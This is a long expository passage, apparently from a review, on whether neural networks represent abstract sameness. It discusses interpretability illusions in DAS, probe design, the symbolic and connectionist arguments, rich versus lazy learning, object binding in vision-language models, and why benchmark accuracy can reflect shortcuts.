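An intervention that changes the answer as predicted can still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that simply outputs its input. For an input x, the hidden values and the output are

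h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third neuron carries the input, x, to the output. The first neuron also contains x but has no effect on the output, so a probe could read x perfectly from a neuron that the network doesn't use. The second neuron could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and we want the network to behave as if it were 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value does this, but so does copying the activity along the diagonal between the first two neurons. The two inputs differ by 4 on the first neuron and by 0 on the second, and copying along the diagonal spreads this difference equally over both, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works even though neither neuron normally carries information to the output. It uses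 the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally 0.

DAS searches for whatever subspace gives the predicted answers, so it can find such a diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a task that involves identifying which of two people received something. They applied DAS to a component that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. Copying the activity along the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% when they left out the part of that direction that can't affect later layers. If the component carried the information, copying its entire activity should have had at least as much effect, but this slightly strengthened the preference.

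In the residual stream, by contrast, the direction DAS found passed the same checks. Copying along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model now favoured the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads don't read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because all later processing at that position depends on it, so nothing can bypass the intervention.

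Lepori and colleagues applied DAS to the residual stream for this reason. An illusion would also not easily explain why exchanging colours and shapes worked in the early layers but failed from layer 5 onwards. A method flexible enough to create the effect would presumably have created it in later layers too. The objection applies less to the "same" and "different" directions because they were found without DAS, using probes trained to predict a pair's relation, not to change the network's answer.

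A more general objection is that the search can be too flexible. DAS rotates the axes, which is a linear operation, but the theory behind it doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task.

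The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activity in a layer. The activity then identifies the input, so a flexible enough function can use it to compute anything that follows from the input, including whether two objects match. A further assumption is that some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output. The function can therefore also convert any result the algorithm requires into activity that leads to the right answer, so in effect the function carries out the algorithm and the network only produces the matching output.

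One of their experiments used a task much like RMTS. The input is four lists of numbers, and the network has to compute whether

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

Researchers trained a small network to more than 99% accuracy and tested whether it first computes whether the items in each of two pairs are equal, then compares the two results. With a linear alignment, interventions worked well in the first two layers and much less well in the third, which seems to show where the network stores the two results. With a non-linear alignment, interventions worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so they no longer pointed to particular layers. The non-linear method also reached more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

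This doesn't refute the linear results, because the theorem doesn't cover them. But Sutter and colleagues point out that restricting the search to linear functions assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Linear alignment also sometimes scored higher than the language model it was applied to, so even a linear search may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers debating probes ran into the same problem and never settled how complex a probe should be.

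It would help to run the same search on an untrained network of the same design and see how much of the effect remains. It would also help to test the alignment on objects not used in the search. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments with language models, a flexible alignment learned with one set of names failed on sentences with other names, which showed that it was a product of the search. Lepori and colleagues tested their subspaces and probes on new images, but the images showed the same 256 objects.

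### Training a decoder on some objects and testing it on others

Leaving some objects out also addresses the third question at the start of this section, whether one signal serves for all objects. An ordinary probe trained on every object can't answer it. Imagine a network that encodes its verdict in two numbers, using the first for pairs of circles and the second for pairs of stars:

| Pair | Activity if "same" | Activity if "different" |
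|---|---|---|
| Circles | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Stars | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A linear probe's accuracy on objects it wasn't trained on measures how far the network shares one signal for "same" across objects. Suppose a network has one number that is positive only when two circles are the same and another that is positive only when two stars are the same, and each number is 0 for the other shape. A probe trained on both shapes can add the numbers and check whether the total is positive. This is always right, so the network would appear to have a single signal. A probe trained only on circles would rely on the first number, so it would be at chance on stars. If the network used the same number for both shapes, that probe would work on stars without further training.

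An intervention with a single vector can be misleading in the same way. Adding (2, 2) to a "different" pair of either shape makes both numbers positive, so the network would switch to "same" for both circles and stars. The single "same" direction that worked at layer 5 of the CLIP transformer could therefore be many object-specific signals that the probe added together. Each patch has 768 numbers, enough for a separate direction for each of the 256 objects. The successful comparisons of summed codes make object-specific signals less likely, but a direct test would learn the direction from pairs of some objects and add it to pairs of others. In the example, a direction learned from circles would not change the network's answer for stars.

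Other geometric measures use distances. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) trained four kinds of network to recognise rules in rows of three pictures. One rule, "constant shape", requires all the objects in the row to have the same shape. They trained each network on 35 of the 40 rules and tested it on the other five. In each test trial, the network received a sample row that followed one of these five rules, and two rows to choose from. A trial counted as correct if the network's representation of the sample was closer to that of the row with the same rule than to that of the other row.

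All the rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points in the network's space. The probability of an error depends mainly on how far apart the centres of two clouds are compared with their spread, on how many dimensions the clouds spread over, and on how much of the spread lies along the line between the centres. Shang and colleagues combine these into a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, and predict

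error = H(SNR)

where H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. A ratio of 0 gives an error rate of 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 16% and a ratio of 2 gives 2%. The predictions closely matched the measured errors in all four networks. They concern the same distances that decide whether a trial is correct, so some agreement was to be expected, but it is notable that so few quantities were enough. The best network made errors on 26.8% of the trials that the researchers also gave to people, who made errors on 27.0%.

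These measures show how a network arranges relations, but testing whether it would use that arrangement to answer a question takes an intervention. The measures do suggest why generalisation might have limits. As training pulled the clouds apart, the representations of the held-out rules moved increasingly into the small set of dimensions that separated the 35 training rules, so the networks were encoding new relations using differences that mattered for the old ones. A similar constraint may limit the CLIP transformer's comparison, since sums and averages of known codes stay within the dimensions those codes occupy, while random vectors generally do not.

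## Symbolic and connectionist readings

The CLIP transformer compares many codes correctly but fails on random ones. The question of whether such a limited comparison counts as representing sameness is part of an older dispute about what thinking is. On the symbolic view, thinking means applying rules to symbols, much as a computer program operates on variables. Connectionists explain thinking through learned connections between simple units, with no explicit rules or symbols.

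### The argument from variables

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist models are poorly equipped to describe human reasoning. They stressed systematicity, which means that some abilities come together. Someone who understands "red square" and "blue circle" also understands "red circle". Gary Marcus later made a more specific case about relations such as identity. Applied to sameness, the argument runs as follows:

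1. Sameness applies to any two items, including items the learner has never met.
2. Only an operation on variables guarantees this. The rule "x equals y", for any x and y, doesn't refer to particular items, so a new item requires no new learning.
3. An ordinary network learns associations among the features in its training data.
4. So an ordinary network lacks the relation, unless it implements variables.

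*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates Marcus's position in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argued that the mind represents relationships between variables and can freely extend them to new instances, whereas standard multilayer networks don't naturally generalise beyond the part of the input space they were trained on.

*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes a copying task that Marcus used in 1998 to illustrate the problem. The learner is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which end in 0 (for example, 1010 → 1010). It is then tested on odd numbers, such as 1011. People typically copy these without trouble, but standard networks typically fail. Training changes the weights from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity, so the weights from the last digit, which is always 0, keep their random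 starting values. The network also learns to always output 0 as the last digit, so it will probably turn 1011 into 1010.

Other rules besides copying also fit the training data. With four binary digits, there are eight even numbers for training and eight odd numbers held out. A one-to-one mapping that copies the even numbers could still match odd inputs to odd outputs in 8! = 40,320 ways. Copying stands out to a person, but nothing in a fully connected network favors it over the other mappings.

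In 1999, Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn a pattern of repetition. After hearing sequences of the form ABA, such as "li na li", the infants distinguished sequences of new syllables that followed the pattern from those that didn't. Marcus and colleagues argued that a broad class of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, could not learn a general solution. Several researchers soon presented networks that learned at least part of the task. But *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the two sides never agreed on what sort of generalisation would settle the matter.

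Geiger and colleagues also object that the symbolic reading can become circular. If success on new items always shows that a learner has symbols, then newborns, who detect repetition in speech, have them, and so do bees. The symbolic reading then can't explain why some same-different tasks are so much harder than others.

Graded accounts of abstraction deny the first premise, at least for animals. On this view, which Geiger and colleagues take from comparative psychology, pigeons, crows and baboons extend sameness to new items, but imperfectly. Their accuracy depends on how varied the training items were, and learning can take tens of thousands of trials. If no animal's judgement extends reliably to all items, a theory doesn't have to explain what guarantees that it will. This reply is weaker for adult humans, because most of them gave all-or-none answers in the experiments with displays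 of many icons.

### Letters that never appeared in training

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) proved a precise version of the third premise in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*. After learning that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones, most people will say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z has appeared before.

Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to word w after training on data D. Let τ be an operation that swaps Y and Z wherever they are the second letter of a word. The theorem needs two conditions:

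L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

τ(D) = D

The first means that swapping the letters in both the training data and the test word makes no difference to the rating. The second holds because the training data contain no Y or Z. Since τ turns YY into YZ, it follows that

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

The learner must give both words the same rating, so it can't have learned the rule.

Whether a network meets the first condition depends on how the experimenter codes the letters. A network starts by multiplying its input w by a matrix of weights C. If swapping the letters amounts to multiplying the input by a matrix T, then

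C w = (C T⁻¹)(T w)

so a network with weights C T⁻¹ treats the swapped input exactly as the first network treats the original. When T is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, ordinary training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce either network. The ratings of YY and YZ may then differ in a single run, but only by chance.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues checked this with networks of one to three hidden layers. They trained them on the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 words with two different letters, using three codes with 26 numbers per letter:

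| Code | Ratings of YY and ZZ compared with YZ and ZY |
|---|---|
| A single 1, in a different position for each letter ("one-hot") | No consistent difference |
| Random numbers in all positions, with every two letters' codes at right angles | No consistent difference |
| Three 1s in random positions | Higher on average, but imperfectly so |

The theorem covers the first two codes but not the third, in which letters share some of their active units. Brugiapaglia and colleagues compare this with work by Prickett, Traylor and Pater (2019), who trained a network without variables to repeat syllables. The network partly generalised to new syllables and speech sounds, but not to new values of the features that made up the sounds.

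The proof applies to networks whose first layer can take any weights, so it does not cover a CNN, which has to use the same filter everywhere in the image. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) mentions such weight sharing as one remedy, along with built-in copying and special codes for repeated items. In Marcus's copying task, a network that used one set of weights for every digit would learn to copy the last digit by learning to copy the others. A defender of symbols could reply that the designer has then built in "for every position x", which is close to building in a variable.

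### Networks that learn equality for new vectors

Geiger and colleagues agree that the networks Marcus described fail, but they blame the codes. If every item or property has its own input unit, a new item or property activates a unit that was always zero in training, and the weights from that unit are still random. They say that all the earlier experiments, on both sides, used codes of this kind. They used lists of random numbers instead, so that every object activates every unit, and tested the networks on objects that never appeared in training:

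| Task | Network | Training examples needed for good results on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a = b | One hidden layer | Upwards of 1,000 for near-perfect accuracy |
| Continue a sequence as ABA | Recurrent | Tens of thousands |
| Decide whether (a = b) = (c = d) | Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 |
| The same, reusing a network trained on a = b | Three copies of that network | Under 2,000 after the training on a = b |

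For the sequences, the network saw only correct examples, as the infants had. It trained many times on 380 sequences made from 20 items. It became almost perfect quickly on those items and much more slowly on new ones.

In the last experiment, two copies of the equality network each processed one pair, and a third compared their hidden activity. Before any training on the harder task, this combined network scored above chance. It did well when one pair matched and the other didn't, but poorly when both pairs had the same relation. We would expect this if two pairs with the same relation produce similar but rarely identical activity. Geiger and colleagues connected the copies by hand, and acknowledge that this presupposes the structure of the task. Applying the same weights to whatever fills the two input positions also resembles an operation on variables, so a symbolic theorist could cite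 this result too.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that networks don't need symbolic operators to learn equality. But their explanation in terms of codes is incomplete, because the second code in Brugiapaglia and colleagues' experiment also activated every unit, and the networks that used it failed. The two results are compatible if generalization depends on how far new codes overlap with the training codes. Geiger and colleagues trained their equality networks on over a thousand objects with ten numbers each, so any new object was a combination of training objects. In Brugiapaglia and colleagues' experiment, the 24 training letters left two of the 26 dimensions unused, and the codes for Y and Z lay entirely in those two. The third premise therefore holds in a narrower form: ordinary training does not extend the rule to directions in which the training objects never varied.

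A second limit is in telling near-identical objects apart. Geiger and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can add up the differences |xᵢ − yᵢ| and answer "same" if the total is below a threshold, which makes it a bitmap subtractor with some tolerance. They then prove that no such network can match equality exactly, because its outputs vary continuously with its inputs. If the "same" output is higher than the "different" output for (x, x), it is also higher for (x, x + ε) when ε is small enough. The threshold can be arbitrarily small, but it can't be zero unless a tie counts as "same".

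This differs from the rule "x equals y", but the difference matters less for images. Pixels take a limited number of values, so two different bitmaps can't be arbitrarily close together, and a low enough threshold would separate every pair of different bitmaps from identical pairs. The proof therefore doesn't show that networks are unable to represent exact sameness of images. However, the CLIP transformer's errors on rectangles suggest that training often doesn't lead to such a low threshold.

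### A four-neuron network and the pairs it gets wrong

Tong and Pehlevan's hand-built network reduces each object to the sum of its numbers, s₁ or s₂. Its four hidden neurons receive s₁ + s₂, −(s₁ + s₂), s₁ − s₂ and −(s₁ − s₂), and each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first two outputs therefore add up to |s₁ + s₂| and the last two to |s₁ − s₂|, which gives the score whose sign decides the answer:

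f = |s₁ + s₂| − ρ |s₁ − s₂|

For identical objects with sum s, f = 2|s|, so the network outputs "same" unless s is zero, as it is for (1, −1, 0, 0).

For two different objects made of random numbers, s₁ and s₂ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Let p = s₁ + s₂ and q = s₁ − s₂. These are also normally distributed with equal variance, and their covariance is Var(s₁) − Var(s₂) = 0, so they are independent. If we plot (p, q) as a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The network correctly answers "different" when |p| < ρ|q|, which means that the point lies within an angle of arctan ρ from the q axis. By symmetry we need only consider angles from 0 to π/2, so

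P(correct) = arctan ρ ÷ (π/2) = (2/π) arctan ρ

With ρ = 10 and equal numbers of identical and different pairs, overall accuracy is about 97%.

This network classifies an object and a shuffled copy of it as "same", and all one-hot codes are shuffled copies of one another. The objects (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both sum to 1, so f = 2 − ρ × 0 = 2 for any ρ. The network that scores 97% on random objects would therefore classify every pair of one-hot objects as "same" and score 50%.

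A test on random objects would not reveal this counterexample, because two random sums are almost never exactly equal. The counterexample follows from the formula for the hand-built network, and *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* does not claim that training produces exactly that network. In a trained network, a neuron that subtracts one weighted sum from another, using weights u₁ to u₄, would compute u₁ − u₂ for these two objects, and this difference is rarely zero.

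### Rich and lazy learning

Tong and Pehlevan trained larger networks of the same type and varied how much the hidden layer changes during training, which they call learning richness. For an input x that joins the two objects into one list, the network computes

f(x) = (1 / γ√d) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where d is the length of each object, wᵢ are the weights into hidden neuron i, φ replaces negative values with zero and aᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output. A small γ magnifies the output, so tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, and the hidden layer stays almost as it started. This is the lazy regime. With γ = 1 the weights have to change substantially, which is the rich regime.

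In rich networks, the neurons that favoured "same" weighted both objects in the same way, while those that favoured "different" weighted them with opposite signs. Identical objects therefore cancel out in the "different" neurons, as in the hand-built network. The weights behind the "different" answer also became larger by a factor of about 1.5, which plays the role of ρ.

Using these facts and some rough approximations, Tong and Pehlevan estimate a rich network's accuracy on new objects after training on L objects, for L of at least 3:

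accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first half of the formula assumes that the network gets every identical pair right, and the second half is for different pairs. With L = 5, the square root is √(40 / 14.84) ≈ 1.64 and Φ(1.64) ≈ 0.95, so the accuracy is about 97.5%. Three objects give about 91%. The formula doesn't contain d, and the simulations matched it closely.

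Overlap again explains why five objects are enough here when 24 letters were not enough for Brugiapaglia and colleagues. A new random object overlaps slightly with each training object, which gives the network something to compare, whereas the codes for Y and Z didn't overlap with those for the other letters at all.

The theorem about letters also implies that these rich networks have a blind spot. If each object has 512 numbers and training used five objects, the training objects span only five dimensions. Rotating a new object z within the other 507 dimensions gives an object z′ that can be very different from z but has the same overlap as z with each training object. The rotation leaves the training data unchanged, so by the theorem, a network trained this way is as likely to answer "same" to (z, z′) as to (z, z). Random pairs are almost never like this, so accuracy on them can still be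 high. Nobody seems to have run this test on these networks. Training on more objects would shrink the blind spot, which would disappear once the objects spanned all 512 dimensions.

A lazy network can't develop the matching and opposite weights, so it has to rely on statistical differences that its random hidden layer already picks up, such as the larger variance of the total in identical pairs. Tong and Pehlevan prove that its error is at most of the order of exp(−L/d²), where L is the number of training objects and d is their length. Keeping the error constant therefore requires, at worst, a number of objects proportional to d², so doubling their length could require four times as many. The bound doesn't prove that fewer objects would fail, but the simulations followed roughly the same pattern, and lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of objects.

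Tong and Pehlevan call the rich networks' behaviour "conceptual" and the lazy networks' behaviour "perceptual". They speculate that people may learn more like the rich networks and pigeons more like the lazy ones. If so, people and pigeons could be the same kind of learner and differ only in how richly they learn, and the symbolic argument would be wrong to draw a sharp line between them. But researchers don't yet know how to measure richness in a living brain. The label "conceptual" also implies more than the experiments test. The rich networks are insensitive to object length, d, only in the sense that separate networks, each trained on objects of one length, all do well. No single network had to handle objects of different lengths, as a person who understands sameness presumably could.

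### Three image tasks

Tong and Pehlevan repeated the comparison on images, still using a network with one hidden layer and no convolution. In each task, they tested the networks on patterns, shapes or classes that were absent from training.

| Task | What counts as "same" | Effect of richer learning |
|---|---|---|
| PSVRT | Identical random patterns in different places | Fewer training patterns needed; no loss of accuracy in larger images |
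| Pentomino | The same shape made of five squares, possibly rotated | Fewer training shapes needed; some loss in larger images |
| CIFAR-100 | Two photographs from the same class, such as two leopards | Generally better with few training classes, but the richest network did worst |

Tong and Pehlevan allowed patterns only in the cells of a grid, which may explain why their PSVRT result appears to contradict that of Kim and colleagues, whose CNNs often failed to learn in larger images. Tong and Pehlevan's standard image has 25 cells and therefore 300 pairs of places, compared with tens of thousands of relative placements in Kim and colleagues' largest images.

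The weights suggest that a network can need fewer subtraction templates than Ricci and colleagues assumed. In images divided into a two-by-two grid, some neurons had the same weights in two adjacent cells and exactly opposite weights in the other two. If the two rows have opposite weights, the neuron subtracts one pattern from the other whenever they are in different rows, which covers four of the six possible pairs of cells. A network might cover many placements with few templates in this way, so success in larger images is weaker evidence against templates than it seems.

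Gülçehre and Bengio introduced the Pentomino task to show the value of teaching a task in stages, and a similar network failed at it in their earlier work. The rich networks learned it without stages. There are only 18 shapes, counting mirror images separately, so the test covers few new objects, but recognising rotated copies takes more than subtracting pixels.

CIFAR-100 is the exception to the trend. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the richest network may have fitted individual training images too closely, since the photographs are complex and the training set is limited. So richness favours a general comparison when the training examples leave few other ways to succeed, but with more complicated images it may help a network to memorise. The networks received these photographs as features from VGG-19, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of animal and object,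 so VGG-19 had probably already learned from images like those in the held-out classes, even though the networks had not been trained to compare them. In all three tasks, the reported accuracy is the best test accuracy a network reached during training, which slightly overstates performance.

### Implementing symbols or replacing them

Symbolic theorists can accept these successes. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network can implement a symbol system, just as transistors implement a program. The rule would then still explain the thinking, while the network would explain how the brain carries out the rule. Geiger and colleagues consider this part of the dispute increasingly a matter of terminology, since a network without an explicit operator may still contain elements that play the same causal role.

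The dispute can be tested empirically if the two readings predict different errors. A symbol system stores each item in a slot and checks whether the contents of two slots are equal. A network that faithfully implements such a system gives the same answers, so no test of answers can distinguish the two. The result of a graded comparison, by contrast, depends on how similar two codes are and how much they resemble codes from training.

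| Change | Symbol system, or a faithful implementation | Graded comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Make two different items more alike | Still answers "different" while the stored contents differ | Answers "same" more and more often |
| Use codes unlike any in training | No effect | Accuracy falls as the codes become less familiar |
| Replace the contents of one slot | The answer follows the new contents | The answer follows only if the new contents are familiar enough |

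Real implementations are noisy, so a few errors don't refute the symbolic reading. If the network errs because it misread an item and stored the wrong contents, the rule plus some noise still explains its behaviour. But if its errors depend on how similar two correctly stored items are, similarity explains the behaviour and the rule is at best an approximation.

Arbitrary codes are the hardest case for networks. The standard networks gave no consistent output for YY and YZ under one-hot codes, and the CLIP transformer's comparison failed on random vectors. A symbol system would handle both, so these networks don't implement one that covers every possible code. They could still implement one with a limited range. A pocket calculator can't add numbers with more digits than its display, but that limit isn't evidence that it adds by association.

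A network that follows a rule over a limited range should fail differently from one that compares by similarity. To test this, researchers could start with codes from training and move them step by step towards unfamiliar directions. The rule-following network should remain accurate, even on pairs that differ only slightly, until the codes leave its range. The similarity-based network should lose accuracy gradually, starting with the pairs that differ least. The best-documented errors of the CLIP transformer, on rectangles and lines that differ slightly, fit the second pattern better.

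It is also unclear whether people would pass a test with truly arbitrary codes. The letters Y and Z share strokes with other letters, and readers have seen both thousands of times. In Marcus's copying task, people have seen the digit 1 in other positions and know what it is. Geiger and colleagues similarly compare human perceptual experience and evolution to pretraining, which may supply overlapping codes. A fair comparison would give people an item that activates only neurons that no earlier experience has used, and nobody knows how to do that. A network's failure on arbitrary codes therefore shows that it lacks an unrestricted rule, but not that people have one.

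### Object indices in a vision-language model

Some networks may develop something like slots without a designer building them in. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B keeps track of which features belong together. A system has to bind each colour to the right shape to distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

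Assouel and colleagues showed a vision-language model six coloured shapes with a caption that described five of them, and examined its activity just before it described the sixth. Around layers 19 and 20, the activity mainly reflected the position of the undescribed object. From about layer 23, it reflected the object's colour and shape. This suggests that the model first works out a position and then uses it to look up the features, much as a program uses an address to read what is stored there. The researchers call these addresses position IDs.

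They tested this by intervention. In images with four objects, they took the difference between the model's activity for the objects in two positions and averaged it over many images. This average depends on the positions and hardly at all on the objects in them. Adding it to one object's activity and subtracting it from the other's should swap their addresses, so that the model answers a question about one object's colour with the other's colour. This worked 93–99% of the time in the layers that look up features, but was far less effective in earlier layers.

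The same change to the address works for many different contents, which is better evidence for something like a variable than high accuracy would be. It also bears on a part of Marcus's theory that goes beyond equality. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that the mind distinguishes individuals from kinds. Two identical red squares are one kind of thing but two individuals, and a system must be able to represent both individuals before it can compare them. Separate addresses with the same contents would let it do this.

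The experiments required the model to find and name features, but not to judge whether two objects were the same. Slots make the rule "x equals y" possible, but a network could still compare their contents by loose similarity instead.

The addresses also depended on the contents, which they would not do in a classical symbol system. When many objects shared colours and shapes, the position IDs were weaker and the model made more mistakes. With 16 objects, it described the missing one correctly 79% of the time when the objects were distinctive and 59% when they shared features. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the model's activity at layer 18 with the average activity for the same position in the distinctive images. This raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so the weak position IDs were responsible for part of the drop.

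This weakness matters for the same-different task because identical objects share every feature. Assouel and colleagues never put two identical objects in one image, so their results don't show whether the addresses would still work in that case. They also studied only one model. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that such models get information about the order of objects mainly from the vision encoder and partly from the language model. Strengthening these signals corrected binding errors in natural images. An experiment on sameness could combine the two approaches by showing a model two identical objects among others, swapping the address of one with that of a different object, and checking whether the model's answer changes from "same" to "different".

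## Why benchmark success leaves the answer open

Researchers have looked inside only a few networks in this much detail, so most claims about what AI models can do rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and its main result is accuracy. Problem 1 of the SVRT is a small one. An argument in four steps explains why a high score on such a test doesn't show that a network represents abstract sameness:

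1. A benchmark contains a finite number of images, all made in particular ways.
2. More than one rule that a network could plausibly learn gives the right answer on nearly all of them.
3. Accuracy counts right answers. It doesn't depend on how the network reached them.
4. So accuracy on the benchmark can't tell us which of these rules the network uses.

The first and third steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second, which has to be checked for each benchmark. The second step clearly holds for random patterns, where a loose threshold on matching cells is almost never wrong. The same is true of the random lists that Tong and Pehlevan's hand-built network classifies well, even though the network can't tell an object from a shuffled copy.

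### Whether the argument makes every test worthless

The benchmark argument requires only that rival rules give the same answers on the benchmark but different answers on other images, which an experimenter can make. For example, pixel overlap and sameness of shape give different answers when one shape is a rotated copy of the other. This requirement is much weaker than the thesis, long debated by philosophers of science, that any body of evidence fits more than one theory, perhaps even if it included every possible observation.

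Logically, this argument counts against every test, because new images only make a longer finite list. After 10,000 SVRT images, someone could still define a rule that matches sameness on those images and gives arbitrary answers on all the others. But there is no reason to expect training to produce that rule. The alternatives that matter are the ones a network might really learn, such as comparing colours, corners or small patches. That list is fairly short, and tests can rule out the rules on it. So the argument applies to accuracy on one kind of image, and it gets weaker as tests rule out more of the plausible alternatives.

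Researchers can also test for an easy rule without guessing what it is. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained a deliberately weak classifier alongside a 56-layer network on handwritten digits whose colours largely predicted the digit. The large network scored 99.9% on new coloured digits and the weak one about 97%, but the large network fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits. They propose treating a small gap between the two models' scores as a warning. By that standard, boosting's 98% on problem 1 in 2011 should have made researchers cautious about later scores.

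The method works less well for sameness than for digit recognition. It relies on the assumption that simple solutions to hard problems are suspect, but the exact bitmap subtractor is a very simple program that computes a genuine relation. A weak classifier's success shows that the benchmark has an easy solution, but not whether that solution is unintended.

### How far a pass should change our minds

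Bayes' rule makes the difference between tests precise. Let R be the hypothesis that a network uses the relation and S the hypothesis that it uses a particular shortcut, and suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. After the network passes a test,

P(R | pass) = P(pass | R) P(R) ÷ [P(pass | R) P(R) + P(pass | S) P(S)]

The table starts from even odds, with P(R) = P(S) = 50%. The pass rates are invented for illustration.

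| Test | Pass rate with the relation | Pass rate with the shortcut | Belief in the relation after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images like those in training | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Images chosen to defeat the shortcut | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

A network that represents sameness does equally well on both tests, so the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often a network using the shortcut also passes, which differs between the tests. On the first test, a pass raises the probability that the network represents sameness only from 0.50 to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

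Running more tests of the same kind may add little evidence. If ten tests of the first kind were independent, passing all ten would raise the odds to only (0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Ten independent tests of the second kind would give odds of about six billion to one. But tests are independent in this sense only if, once we know which rule the network uses, its result on one does not help us predict its result on the next. That is rarely true of similar tests. The 10% in the second row might mean that one plausible shortcut in ten works on images of this kind. A network with that shortcut would pass all ten tests, so our belief should stay at about 90% however many we add.

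Tartaglini and colleagues' network trained on random noise, for example, scored high on both coloured shapes and photographs. If it compared small patches, as they suspect, both scores had the same cause and shouldn't count as separate successes. In that case, the curves that exposed the problem were more informative than any number of further photographs would have been.

However, the calculation includes only one shortcut. If a network might be using a third rule that nobody has thought of, a pass also raises the probability of that rule. The 90% is therefore better read as confidence that the network isn't using this particular shortcut.

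### Solving a puzzle without seeing it

The same problem has come up elsewhere in visual reasoning. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, eight pictures that follow a rule sit in a three-by-three grid, and the test-taker picks the missing ninth from a set of options. RAVEN is a large set of computer-generated puzzles of this kind, each with eight options. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) note in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that deep learning programs have beaten people on such puzzles.

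RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one property of the right answer. If the answer is a medium grey triangle, two of the wrong options might differ from it in size, two in colour and three in shape. Six of the eight options would then be medium, six grey and five triangles. Anyone who picks the option with the most common size, colour and shape finds the answer without looking at the puzzle. Networks given only the options scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

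A repaired version, I-RAVEN, changes three properties in every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. Each of the two values of a property appears in exactly four options, so no value is the most common, and networks that see only the options score near chance. A network could score high on the original RAVEN without using the grid, but a high score on I-RAVEN requires using it, though possibly not in the intended way. Moskvichev and colleagues took programs that had beaten people on RAVEN and tested them with variations on each concept. They report that the results suggested the programs had not learned the concepts in a general form.

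Wrong options can also show what kind of mistake a model is making, which accuracy alone would not. Each wrong option in *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) is designed to match a likely mistake. In a rotation task, for instance, one wrong option is a mirror image. A model that keeps choosing it is probably ignoring reflection, as the curve-trained CLIP transformer did.

### Right grids, unintended rules

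Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also called ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the output for a new grid rather than choose from a set of options, so lucky guesses are rare. But Moskvichev and colleagues point out that solving one counting task doesn't show a general grasp of counting, since some other strategy may have worked on that grid. Their ConceptARC benchmark has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per task, or 480 in total. One of the concepts is sameness. Its tasks include keeping only the objects with the same shape, keeping only the lines with the same orientation, and checking whether two halves of a grid are identical.

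In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to produce the grid and state their rule. They classified each rule by hand as capturing the intended idea, fitting the examples in an unintended way, or not fitting them. In one task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 collected the colour codes that occurred least often, sorted them as numbers and returned the second smallest. The codes are arbitrary labels, so their order shouldn't matter, but the rule fitted every example and gave the right output.

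The table shows results with moderate reasoning effort and access to Python. The three middle columns give percentages of the correct grids, and some rows don't add up to 100% because a few rules were too unclear to classify. The last column covers all 480 grids, right or wrong. For text input, it is calculated from the published percentages.

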